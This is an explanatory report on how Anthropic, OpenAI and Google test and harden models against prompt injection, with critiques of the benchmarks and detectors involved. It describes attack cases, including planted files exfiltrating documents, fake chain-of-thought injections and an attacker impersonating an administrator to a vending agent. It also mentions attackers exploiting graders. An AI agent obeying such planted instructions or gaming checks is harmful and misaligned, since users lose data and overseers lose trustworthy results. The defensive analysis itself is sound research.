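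The safeguarded figure for Opus 4.8 changed in July, when Anthropic retested the same model with auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. One attempt succeeded, or 0.08%. Opus 5 had no failures with auto mode. If the 129 environments are independent, the rule for tests with zero failures gives an upper limit on its failure rate of about 3/129, or 2.3%. Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would give a limit of 0.23%, but the ten attempts in each environment are too closely related to count as ten cases.

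That zero is weak evidence about Opus 5 itself. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 also had no failures with auto mode, although Mythos 5 on its own had failed in 71 environments. Auto mode blocked so many attacks that the test could no longer distinguish a weak model from a strong one. The red-teamers had also found these attacks by targeting Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode, so the 2.3% limit doesn't cover an attacker who studies the probes and the classifier to find a way past both.

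The Decoder noted that the zero rate holds only with auto mode and that the rate without it is 3.7%. Claude Cowork, the office-work agent in which Anthropic ran the July test, always includes at least the probes. But VentureBeat warned in its article on Opus 4.8 that a company building its own agent on Anthropic's API doesn't get the product safeguards. The email assistant's developer would do better to start from the figure of 11 broken environments out of 129, and then test the assistant itself.

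*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) describes the results as progress in blocking specific cases of a problem that nobody can prevent in general. An attack from early 2026 shows that a model can block every attack in one test and still be vulnerable to others. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor planted a file in a user's folder and got the agent to send out confidential documents. VentureBeat reports that the attack worked on Opus 4.5, which Shade had not broken once in its first computer-use test with extended thinking.

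### When another model answers

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. When a classifier in Fable 5.1 detects a risky cybersecurity request, it can pass the request to the older Opus 4.8, which answers instead. From September 2026, Anthropic included this fallback in its injection tests, because users encounter it too. The coding results changed dramatically:

| System | Attempts that succeed, without probes | Scenarios broken | Requests that Opus 4.8 answered |
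|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July card | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | None |
| Opus 5, September card | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 57% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 99% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 95% |

The result for Fable 5.1 therefore mostly reflects how Opus 4.8 performed. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the classifier let through only the requests that looked least like cyberattacks. Still, the classifier, which was meant to prevent misuse for hacking, made the system more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. With the probes switched on, the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 falls to 2.05%.

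Both ways of testing are legitimate, but they measure different systems. A customer who wants to use Fable 5.1 for coding needs the 9.26% or 2.05% figure, depending on whether the probes are running. A researcher who wants to know whether Anthropic's training has improved needs results without the fallback. The choice hardly matters on the IPI benchmark, where Opus 4.8 answered 23% of the requests, because the success rate was about 0.07% whichever model answered.

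Gray Swan also found that, after a change in default settings, earlier test runs of the Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. The July card's results for the two modes in Gray Swan's coding test therefore both came from runs with thinking. A saved log of the settings for every run, like the one Goel and colleagues recommend for auditors, makes such an error traceable.

Gray Swan has since trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic will use this version as its main coding test from now on. Its attacks succeed much more often, so the reported success rates will jump again. This time, Anthropic published results from the old and new attackers in the same card, so readers can check whether both rank the models in the same order before combining the results into one series.

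## OpenAI: training models against an automated attacker

Anthropic's system cards report how well finished models resist prompt injections from an automated attacker. OpenAI also builds automated attackers, but it trains its models on the attacks they find. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model trained against one attacker may have learned to resist injections in general or only the kind that attacker writes.

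### The Atlas response loop

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's browser, with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent after an in-house automated attacker found a new class of successful prompt injections. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks.

The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version. The record is much more useful than a pass or fail result because it might show that the agent noticed the instruction but dismissed it as coming from a stranger. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the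 agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

Some of the resulting attacks steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or in OpenAI's tests with human attackers. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent mainly on attacks that succeed against the current version. The company can also imitate attacks it sees on its live products and feed them into the same loop.

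All Atlas users received the retrained agent. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much more resistant the agent became. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need.

### How GPT-Red and its opponents train together

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a stronger attacker that learns while its opponents learn too. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call this self-play. One round works as follows:

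1. The training program picks a task, such as a web search, and one of several defender models to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where GPT-Red may insert text and a harmful goal, such as sending a password to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and revises them. Only the attack it finally submits counts.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it.
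5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Because the defender has to finish its task, it can't earn the reward by stopping work whenever it sees suspicious text.

The rules in step 4 enforce a threat model. GPT-Red may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, such as an email, part of a webpage or a banner advertisement in a screenshot. It may not change the user's standing instructions or the way a tool works. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will alter, and can query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it also sees everything the defender did and how probable each token was, which few real attackers could see.

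An attacker rewarded for winning may also learn to exploit the scoring program. In one case, the instructions banned emojis and symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say such tricks are common. Training on them could teach the defender to satisfy a badly written rule.

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied. When an early attacker trained against nine defenders, its attacks that worked against one didn't always work against the others.

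In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with training against frozen attackers, which don't learn. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, even compared with those trained against a frozen attacker that could test and revise its attacks. During self-play, the attack success rate rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Because the attacker is also changing, a falling success rate during training doesn't show how robust the defender has become, so robustness has to be measured in a separate test.

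OpenAI built GPT-Red from its GPT-5.5 model, using about as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on one of its recent products. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to help train GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

### GPT-Red and human attackers

To test whether GPT-Red could handle unfamiliar situations, OpenAI recreated a public contest in which people had attacked agents with indirect injections. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the attacker, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

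GPT-Red's training accounts for only part of the difference. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them, as GPT-Red could. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss. People did better than the automated search in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, but only when their attempts were combined.

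GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then sent its attack to the agent, posing as a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. This is only one agent, but it shows that an attack developed on a simulation can work on the real system.

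### What the claimed improvements count

OpenAI reports the improvement in GPT-5.6 in several ways. The table expresses the results as attack success rates, where lower is better:

| Test | GPT-5.6 | Earlier model | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest direct-injection benchmark | One sixth as many failures | Best production model four months earlier | One benchmark |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | | GPT-Red's own attempts |
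| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Below 10% | Over 95% for GPT-5.1 | One class of direct injection |
| Recreated contest, attacked by GPT-Red | Below 4% | Higher for each model tested, back to GPT-5.3 | GPT-Red's own attempts, indirect |
| Indirect attacks held out of training | 11% to just under 50% | | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, new datasets and a new domain |

OpenAI reports the sixfold reduction in the first row without the underlying rates, so failures could have fallen from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. The risk to a user would be very different in each case. OpenAI doesn't name the earlier model, although The Hacker News (2026) identifies it as GPT-5.5.

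The 0.05% means one direct injection in 2,000 succeeded. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker used in this test.

A fake chain-of-thought attack imitates the model's own written reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's instruction for a conclusion it has already reached. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of their attacks of this kind and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. However, OpenAI changed much else about its models over the several releases between the two. It had also been training them on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues and with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red.

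The last row reports a harder test. Wallace and colleagues measured how often GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain (web search, for example) and the whole domain of coding with agents. GPT-5.6's resistance rose to between just over 50% and 89%, so nearly half the attacks may still have succeeded in the worst case. Some of these apparent successes may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can make a perfect score impossible. The strongest attacks also aren't typical. Still, these results are a better guide than the 0.05% figure to how GPT-5.6 handles attacks it wasn't trained on.

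### Capability and false refusals

OpenAI acknowledges that a model can seem safer because it refuses more requests or does less. It tested GPT-5.6 for general capability and false refusals, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. But neither the announcement nor the technical paper by Wallace and colleagues gives figures for these tests. Readers therefore can't weigh the reduction in successful attacks against any increase in refused requests, as the email team did when it compared its two candidate versions.

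An earlier OpenAI experiment shows why those figures matter. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to resist attacks and published its scores from before and after training, including those that got worse. They also released the training tasks and their grading programs.

### IH-Challenge: the same model before and after

"IH" stands for instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's system message comes first, then the developer's instructions, the user's and finally any text returned by a tool. Guo and colleagues define the rule with sets. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting from the top. Then

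Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model therefore follows a lower-level instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher one. If the email assistant's developer requires polite language and a user asks for a short reply, the assistant can do both. If a planted email contains an instruction to write an insult, the assistant ignores it because an insult would break the developer's rule. This approach alone wouldn't stop every injection. The newsletter's instruction to end a summary with "marmalade" doesn't conflict with any higher-level instruction, so the assistant must also not treat text in an email as an instruction.

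Each training task has a high-level instruction, a blank space for an attack and a short program that grades the response. The instructions are easy to follow, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so if the model fails, the cause is probably the conflicting instruction and not the difficulty of the task. Guo and colleagues used programs as graders because a model can learn to fool a language-model judge. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password labeled in the instructions as not confidential, and counted refusals of these requests as failures.

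During training, a frozen attacker model filled in the blanks. It tested each attack on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it, so the attacks became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved. These are some of the results:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
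| TensorTrust, harmless requests handled correctly | 91% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Training eliminated every failure on OpenAI's internal injection test but only about a quarter of those on the public one. Science scores didn't change, while the quality of ordinary chat answers fell slightly.

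Guo and colleagues also repeated the training without the harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on tests for false refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in conversations on sensitive topics fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who looked only at robustness would have chosen this version, although it is less useful.

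Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and trained an attacker against it. The attack success rate started low but climbed throughout the attacker's training, even though the model had scored 100% on the internal injection test. They then added an output monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each response for violations of the hierarchy. With the monitor, the success rate was lower on all three sets of tasks, and the attacker improved much more slowly. Extra safeguards of this kind had given the trained model little or no benefit in tests with fixed attacks, so a team that relied on those tests might have removed the monitor.

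Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and offered bonuses for success:

| System | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% of 271 | 33 |
| Trained model | 11.7% of 265 | 52 |
| Trained model with monitor | 7.1% of 268 | 43 |

People made more attempts against the trained model and succeeded less often, though attempts may have risen partly because those who succeeded could stop early. If the tasks are independent, the fall in success rate from 36.2% to 11.7% is about seven standard errors, too large to be chance. The further fall to 7.1% with the monitor is only about 1.8 standard errors, so the monitor's benefit against human attackers is less certain.

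The results of these human attacks are good evidence that the model learned more than how to resist the automated attacker it trained against. But the human attackers targeted the same types of task that the model had practised, so the results don't show how well it would resist attacks in an unfamiliar setting.

### Do GPT-5.6's gains carry over to other attacks?

Suppose the email team trains its assistant against an attacker that keeps sending fake invoices. The assistant may learn to ignore instructions in emails, or it may only learn to distrust invoices. Either lesson would reduce this attacker's success rate to nearly zero. If the assistant only learned to distrust invoices, it has overfitted to this attacker, and the team won't find out until someone else attacks it.

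Anthropic ran such a test in its system card for Opus 5, which includes other companies' models on the indirect-injection benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. The benchmark has only 28 scenarios, so a difference of 0.8 points can't establish a small gain or loss, but the results show nothing close to a sixfold reduction.

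OpenAI's rate of below 4% in its recreated contest is an average over attempts, so it is better compared with the 3.1% success rate of single attempts against Sol than with the 20.0%. The companies' findings differ more on the trend. OpenAI found that each new model was more robust than the last, while Anthropic found almost no change between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's most impressive figures are for direct injections, whereas Anthropic's test uses indirect ones. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-Red's training included indirect attacks through websites, emails, software tools and code, and OpenAI claims progress on these too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of indirect injections in search results and tool responses. GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7% of them and Sol 91.0%, but the entry for GPT-5.5 is blank. Much of the improvement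 may have come with GPT-5.5, in which case OpenAI's results would be compatible with Anthropic's. The card's other injection test can't show whether it did, because GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, reports results only for that second test.

OpenAI's recreated contest compares the two models, but in a way that favours GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained against GPT-5.5 and learned its weaknesses, and GPT-5.6 had then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 would therefore probably do better against GPT-Red even if it were no better than GPT-5.5 at resisting injections from other attackers.

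Results for the smaller GPT-5.6 models also suggest that the companies' tests measure different weaknesses. In OpenAI's test of search results and tool responses, Terra did better than Sol, resisting 94.6% of attacks. In Anthropic's test, Terra did worse than Sol, with attacks succeeding 30.4% of the time within 15 attempts. Luna came last in both tests.

There is also evidence against overfitting. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the original contest against GPT-5.6, and none succeeded, though one was mistakenly graded as a success. GPT-5.6 therefore resists at least some attacks that GPT-Red didn't write. But these attacks were older than the ones in Anthropic's test, and without a score for GPT-5.5, it isn't clear that training on GPT-Red's attacks caused this resistance.

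Anthropic's results also warrant some caution, because the company competes with OpenAI and chose to publish a benchmark on which its own model came first. It picked attacks that worked on several models and tested competitors through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. These choices could help explain why attacks succeeded ten times as often against Sol as against Opus 5. They are a poor explanation for the similar results of GPT-5.5 and Sol, because both faced the same attacks.

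GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that span several messages. In OpenAI's own test of multi-turn jailbreaks, Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, but OpenAI calls these results directional and is still revising the test.

GPT-5.6 is much better than OpenAI's older models at resisting the kinds of attack that GPT-Red writes. It is still unclear whether it resists indirect injections from other attackers better than GPT-5.5 does. OpenAI could find out by training two copies of the same model, one with GPT-Red's attacks and one without, and having outside attackers test both.

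## Google Workspace, HASTE and RvB: updating defences from newly found attacks

OpenAI's automated attacker produces attacks in large numbers, but companies also learn of attacks one at a time, from outside researchers, news reports and their own testers. A single example is too little to train a defence on, so developers generate variants of it. This makes improvement harder to measure, because a defence gets a misleadingly high score if variants of the same attack end up in both the training data and the test.

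### How Google handles a new attack

Google's Gemini models can read a user's emails, documents and calendar in Workspace, its office software. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google updates the defences there. An outside researcher who found, for example, that hidden text in a calendar invitation made Gemini end its summary with the word "marmalade" could report this to Google's AI Vulnerability Rewards Program for a reward. Google also learns of attacks from human testers, automated attack programs and public reports.

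Google's staff reproduce the attack and check whether they already know it. They enter it in a central catalogue by technique and effect, and assign somebody to deal with it. Simula, a data-generation tool from Google Research, then produces variants of the attack. For the marmalade attack, these might reword the instruction or move it to an email or a shared document. Google uses some of the variants as training data and keeps the rest as validation data for testing.

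The defences, which Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes in more detail, need different kinds of update:

| Defence | What it does | How Google updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Remove suspicious links, ask users to confirm risky actions, limit how tools can be combined | Changes a setting or blocks a text pattern |
| Classifiers | Filter out emails and files that contain malicious instructions | Retrains them on the variants |
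| System instructions | Remind the model to do the user's task and ignore planted instructions | Rewords them and tests the new wording |
| Gemini itself | Disregards planted instructions | Trains it on synthetic data and recent attacks |

Fixed rules are the quickest to change, so Google can block the exact text of the marmalade attack while it retrains a classifier to recognise the variants.

To measure an update, Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with the new defence switched on and again with it switched off. This is a good design because any difference between the runs should come from the defence. But Gavish gives no results, neither attack success rates nor false-alarm rates. The post's only figure is a 75% boost in synthetic data generation, which measures the production of training and test data, not how many attacks the defences stop. Gavish also writes that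 Gemini has become "significantly more adept" at disregarding planted instructions, but gives no number. According to the 2025 post, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't measure protection against prompt injection.

Google tests its retrained classifiers on examples it kept out of their training. Gavish doesn't say whether Google keeps out whole attacks or only some variants of each, a choice that can greatly change the test results.

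### How near-duplicates exaggerate improvement

Suppose the email team catalogues ten attacks and has a language model write 20 variants of each. The team's current filter catches 30% of these 200 emails. The team shuffles the emails, retrains the filter on 160 and tests it on the other 40. Assume the retrained filter catches 95% of the variants of any attack it has trained on, but only 35% of the variants of a new attack. The shuffle almost certainly puts some variants of all ten attacks in the training data, so the filter catches about 95% of the test emails and seems to have improved by 65 percentage points.

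Now suppose the team trains the filter on every variant of eight attacks and tests it on the variants of the other two. It catches 35%, an improvement of 5 points. More generally, if a share d of the test emails are variants of attacks in the training data, the measured detection rate is

0.95d + 0.35(1 − d).

Both tests can be useful. The 95% suggests that the filter will stop most people who copy a known attack, and the 35% is a better forecast for new attacks. If a fifth of next month's attacks are copies, the filter will catch 47% of that month's attacks.

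Two held-out attacks are a small sample, even if the team writes many variants of each. The team can learn more by training ten filters, each with a different one of the ten attacks left out, and testing each filter on the attack it was trained without.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this method to 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. It measures detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher with random splits than with splits that left out a dataset. One likely reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so a detector can learn to recognise the datasets that attacks come from instead of the attacks themselves.

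Exact copies have a similar effect. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), researchers added 20% of the test set to the training data of a model that analyses code. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

Detectors don't always do worse on new attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions. Each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, and the detector still caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four families have the same aim, which may make an unseen family easier to recognise.

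Developers can look for near-duplicates before they run a test. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) counts the test prompts that share a run of 13 words with the training data. A paraphrase may share no such run, so the paper also uses numerical representations of the prompts to compare the meaning of each test prompt with that of the most similar training prompt.

Whether a detector catches an attack can depend more on the surrounding text than on the attack itself. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a public benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data had included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

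PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into the product records that a customer-service agent's tools return. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so having seen the wording didn't help. Splitting the data by attack would not reveal this kind of weakness. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which tests a detector of attempts to extract private text, has separate tests for new surrounding content, new attack templates and both together.

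PIGuard also shows why the threshold matters. At its default setting, it wrongly flagged at least one harmless tool output in 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks, which helps explain why agents using it completed only 39% of their legitimate tasks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

### Gemini before and after training on attacks

Google has published attack success rates for Gemini without the other Workspace defences. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the Flash versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, before and after Google added attacks to the model's training.

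In these tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event that contains planted text. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the attacker private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, so the same planted text has to work on many conversations. Shi and colleagues developed each text on one set of conversations and measured its success on another.

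Three programs wrote the attacks. TAP revises the planted text according to how close Gemini's response comes to the action the attacker wants. In Actor-Critic, one model writes the text and another suggests improvements, based on how probable the action has become. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the action more probable. An attacker could spend less than $10 to create a text that was highly successful against Gemini 2.0.

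To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers gave successful attacks to a language model, which wrote thousands more. To get examples of good responses, they added a warning against revealing private information to the prompt, then kept the responses that ignored the attack and completed the user's request. The training data included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool.

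They then ran the three programs afresh against Gemini 2.5. These are the success rates of the best text each program found:

| Scenario | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, included in training | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, left out of training | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
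| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average of the six percentage-point drops. But an attacker can choose the program that works best. TAP's success rate roughly halved in the email scenario but barely changed in the calendar scenario, where TAP needed half as many queries as before to find its best text.

Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against old attacks than in the adaptive tests. The researchers replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that the training had left out. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

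The tests include new tools and conversations but no new attack families, because the same three programs supplied attacks for both training and testing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call any protection against other attacks "unquantifiable". The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that such protection is limited, because their search succeeded every time against agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence.

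The results also don't isolate the effect of the training. Gemini 2.5 is more capable than 2.0, and Shi and colleagues think this probably made attacks in ordinary language more effective. They had seen earlier versions of Gemini become easier to attack as the models got better at following instructions. As with GPT-5.6, comparing the model with a copy trained without the attacks would separate the two effects.

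In the calendar scenario, a simple warning lowered TAP's success rate more than the training did. When the researchers added an instruction after the planted text not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 fell from 100% to 10.8%, even though TAP could adapt to the warning. Against Gemini 2.5 with the warning, the rate was 6.2%. But such a warning could also stop Gemini from sending a passport number to a travel agent at the user's request. The researchers suspect that the warning works best in simple tests like theirs, where the attacker needs only one action.

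Google cites Gemini's score on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, as evidence that the training didn't make the model less useful. Gemini matched other leading models there, but the score doesn't measure how often an agent wrongly ignores legitimate content in an email.

### HASTE: retraining a detector on the attacks it misses

Google's process begins when somebody finds an attack. HASTE generates its own, looking for prompts that a detector misses. Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, started with about 4,500 malicious prompts. The researchers, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, used 3,500 of them to generate new attacks and held out 1,000 for testing. Each round works as follows:

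1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes 500 new prompts, each based on five existing ones.
2. In some versions of the experiment, a program alters the new prompts by paraphrasing them, changing capitals and spacing, or putting them in another format.
3. GPT-4o responds to each prompt, and a judge model scores the response for harm from 1 to 10.
4. The detector classifies the prompts, along with an equal number of harmless ones from a separate collection of about 40,000.
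5. In versions that search for missed attacks, malicious prompts that the detector failed to flag become examples for the next round.

The main experiments ran for ten rounds, with retraining only at the fifth and tenth.

The third step is meant to remove prompts that don't work as attacks. In the first round, 65% of new prompts got the lowest score, 1. The paper gives the cut-off as 2 in one place and 1 in another, so it isn't clear how many of these prompts remained. The detector may have trained partly on harmless prompts treated as attacks.

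The original detector, an open model from Protect AI, classified 82.1% of the held-out test prompts correctly. The table compares four ways of producing new prompts:

| Source of new prompts | Original detector's accuracy on them, round 10 | Held-out accuracy, retrained at round 5 | Held-out accuracy, retrained at round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 93.5% | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| Original prompts, paraphrased | 66.2% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
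| Missed attacks | 55.2% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Missed attacks, paraphrased | 31.8% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

Searching for missed attacks clearly produces harder prompts. Combined with paraphrasing, it reduced the original detector's accuracy on new prompts from 95.9% to 37.0% in one round, and nine more rounds lowered it only to 31.8%. The total drop of 64 points is the main figure in the paper's abstract. It shows how well HASTE finds attacks that the original detector misses, but it doesn't measure how much retraining helps.

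On the held-out test, paraphrasing the original prompts worked as well as searching for missed attacks. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test is too easy to show the extra robustness from training on harder prompts, but they would need a harder test to establish this. They do show that searching for missed attacks needs fewer rounds than generating new prompts without altering them.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which errors the retraining fixed. The next table gives error rates at round 5 for a version that bases each new prompt on three original prompts and two missed attacks. In the altered test, a program changed the wording, spacing and format of both malicious and harmless prompts.

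| Error | Unaltered test, original detector | Unaltered test, retrained | Altered test, original detector | Altered test, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on harmless prompts | 29.6% | 9.7% | 72.4% | 9.7% |
| Missed attacks: disguised text | 7.2% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| Missed attacks: disguised goals | 4.7% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks: role play | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 11.8% |
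| Missed attacks: other | 5.5% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |

On unaltered prompts, most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. On altered prompts, the retrained detector misses more attacks of every type, including seven times as many role-play attacks. The original detector caught more of them partly because it flagged nearly everything that looked odd, including 72.4% of harmless prompts. The retrained detector is much more useful despite these misses. Comparing both detectors at the same false-alarm rate, as Liu does, would show whether retraining made the detector better at telling attacks from harmless prompts or only less likely to flag any prompt.

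The paper gives the same error rates for another version of HASTE that trained on altered prompts, although the two versions have different overall accuracies on the unaltered test, so at least one of its tables must contain a mistake. It also gives false-alarm rates only for the original detector and for round 5. By then, versions that used missed attacks had rates of about 10%, while basing new prompts only on unaltered originals had raised the rate to 36.5%.

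The held-out prompts come from the same pool as the training prompts and cover the same four types of attack, so the test doesn't measure how well a detector handles a new type. Chen and colleagues removed duplicates, but reworded copies could remain. Liu tested what appears to be the same original detector on AgentDojo, where it caught 0.7% of injections at a 1% false-alarm rate. In HASTE's unaltered test, the original detector caught at least 92.8% of each type of attack, though with far more false alarms. A high score on HASTE's test is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would protect an agent that reads emails.

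### RvB: changing the rules without retraining

RvB, short for "Red Team vs. Blue Team", improves a defence by adding written rules. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two teams of language models take turns attacking and repairing a guardrail, a filter that checks each prompt against a list of rules. The guardrail screened prompts for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model that the researchers chose for its weak safeguards.

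In each round, the red team takes harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and tries up to 30 jailbreaks for each. The blue team looks for common patterns in the jailbreaks that worked and writes rules to block them. It checks the new rules on harmless prompts, three for each harmful one, before the red team attacks again. Unlike GPT-Red and its opponents, the teams' models do not learn through training, so only the rules change.

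The baseline is the original guardrail. In the first round, the red team eventually got every request past it, taking an average of 1.5 attempts. By the fourth round, the red team succeeded on 55% of the requests, and successful jailbreaks took an average of 11.09 attempts.

The 45% figure is better evidence than a replay of old attacks, because the red team wrote new jailbreaks against the latest rules. But each round tests the rules from the round before, so the figure measures the guardrail after three updates. The researchers tested the fourth update only on saved jailbreaks and public benchmarks. Later versions of the guardrail blocked more of the saved jailbreaks than earlier versions, which shows that new rules didn't undo old ones. This result is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because the blue team had written its rules from the same jailbreaks.

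Huang and colleagues report a false refusal rate near 0%. They measured it on the same harmless prompts that the blue team used to check its rules, so the rate could be higher on requests from real users.

The abstract also reports a 90% success rate from a separate experiment, in which the blue team repaired ten vulnerabilities in pharmacy software. The baseline was a group of agents that worked together without an opposing red team. Up to 60% of that group's repairs stopped the attack by breaking the service, while none of RvB's repairs broke it.

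The guardrail's final test also included prompts from four public benchmarks, but these were far easier to block than the red team's jailbreaks. On one of them, JailbreakBench, the original guardrail already blocked 96% of prompts, and the final one blocked 99%. There was almost no room for improvement, so the result can't show whether the new rules stop other kinds of jailbreak that would have beaten the original guardrail.

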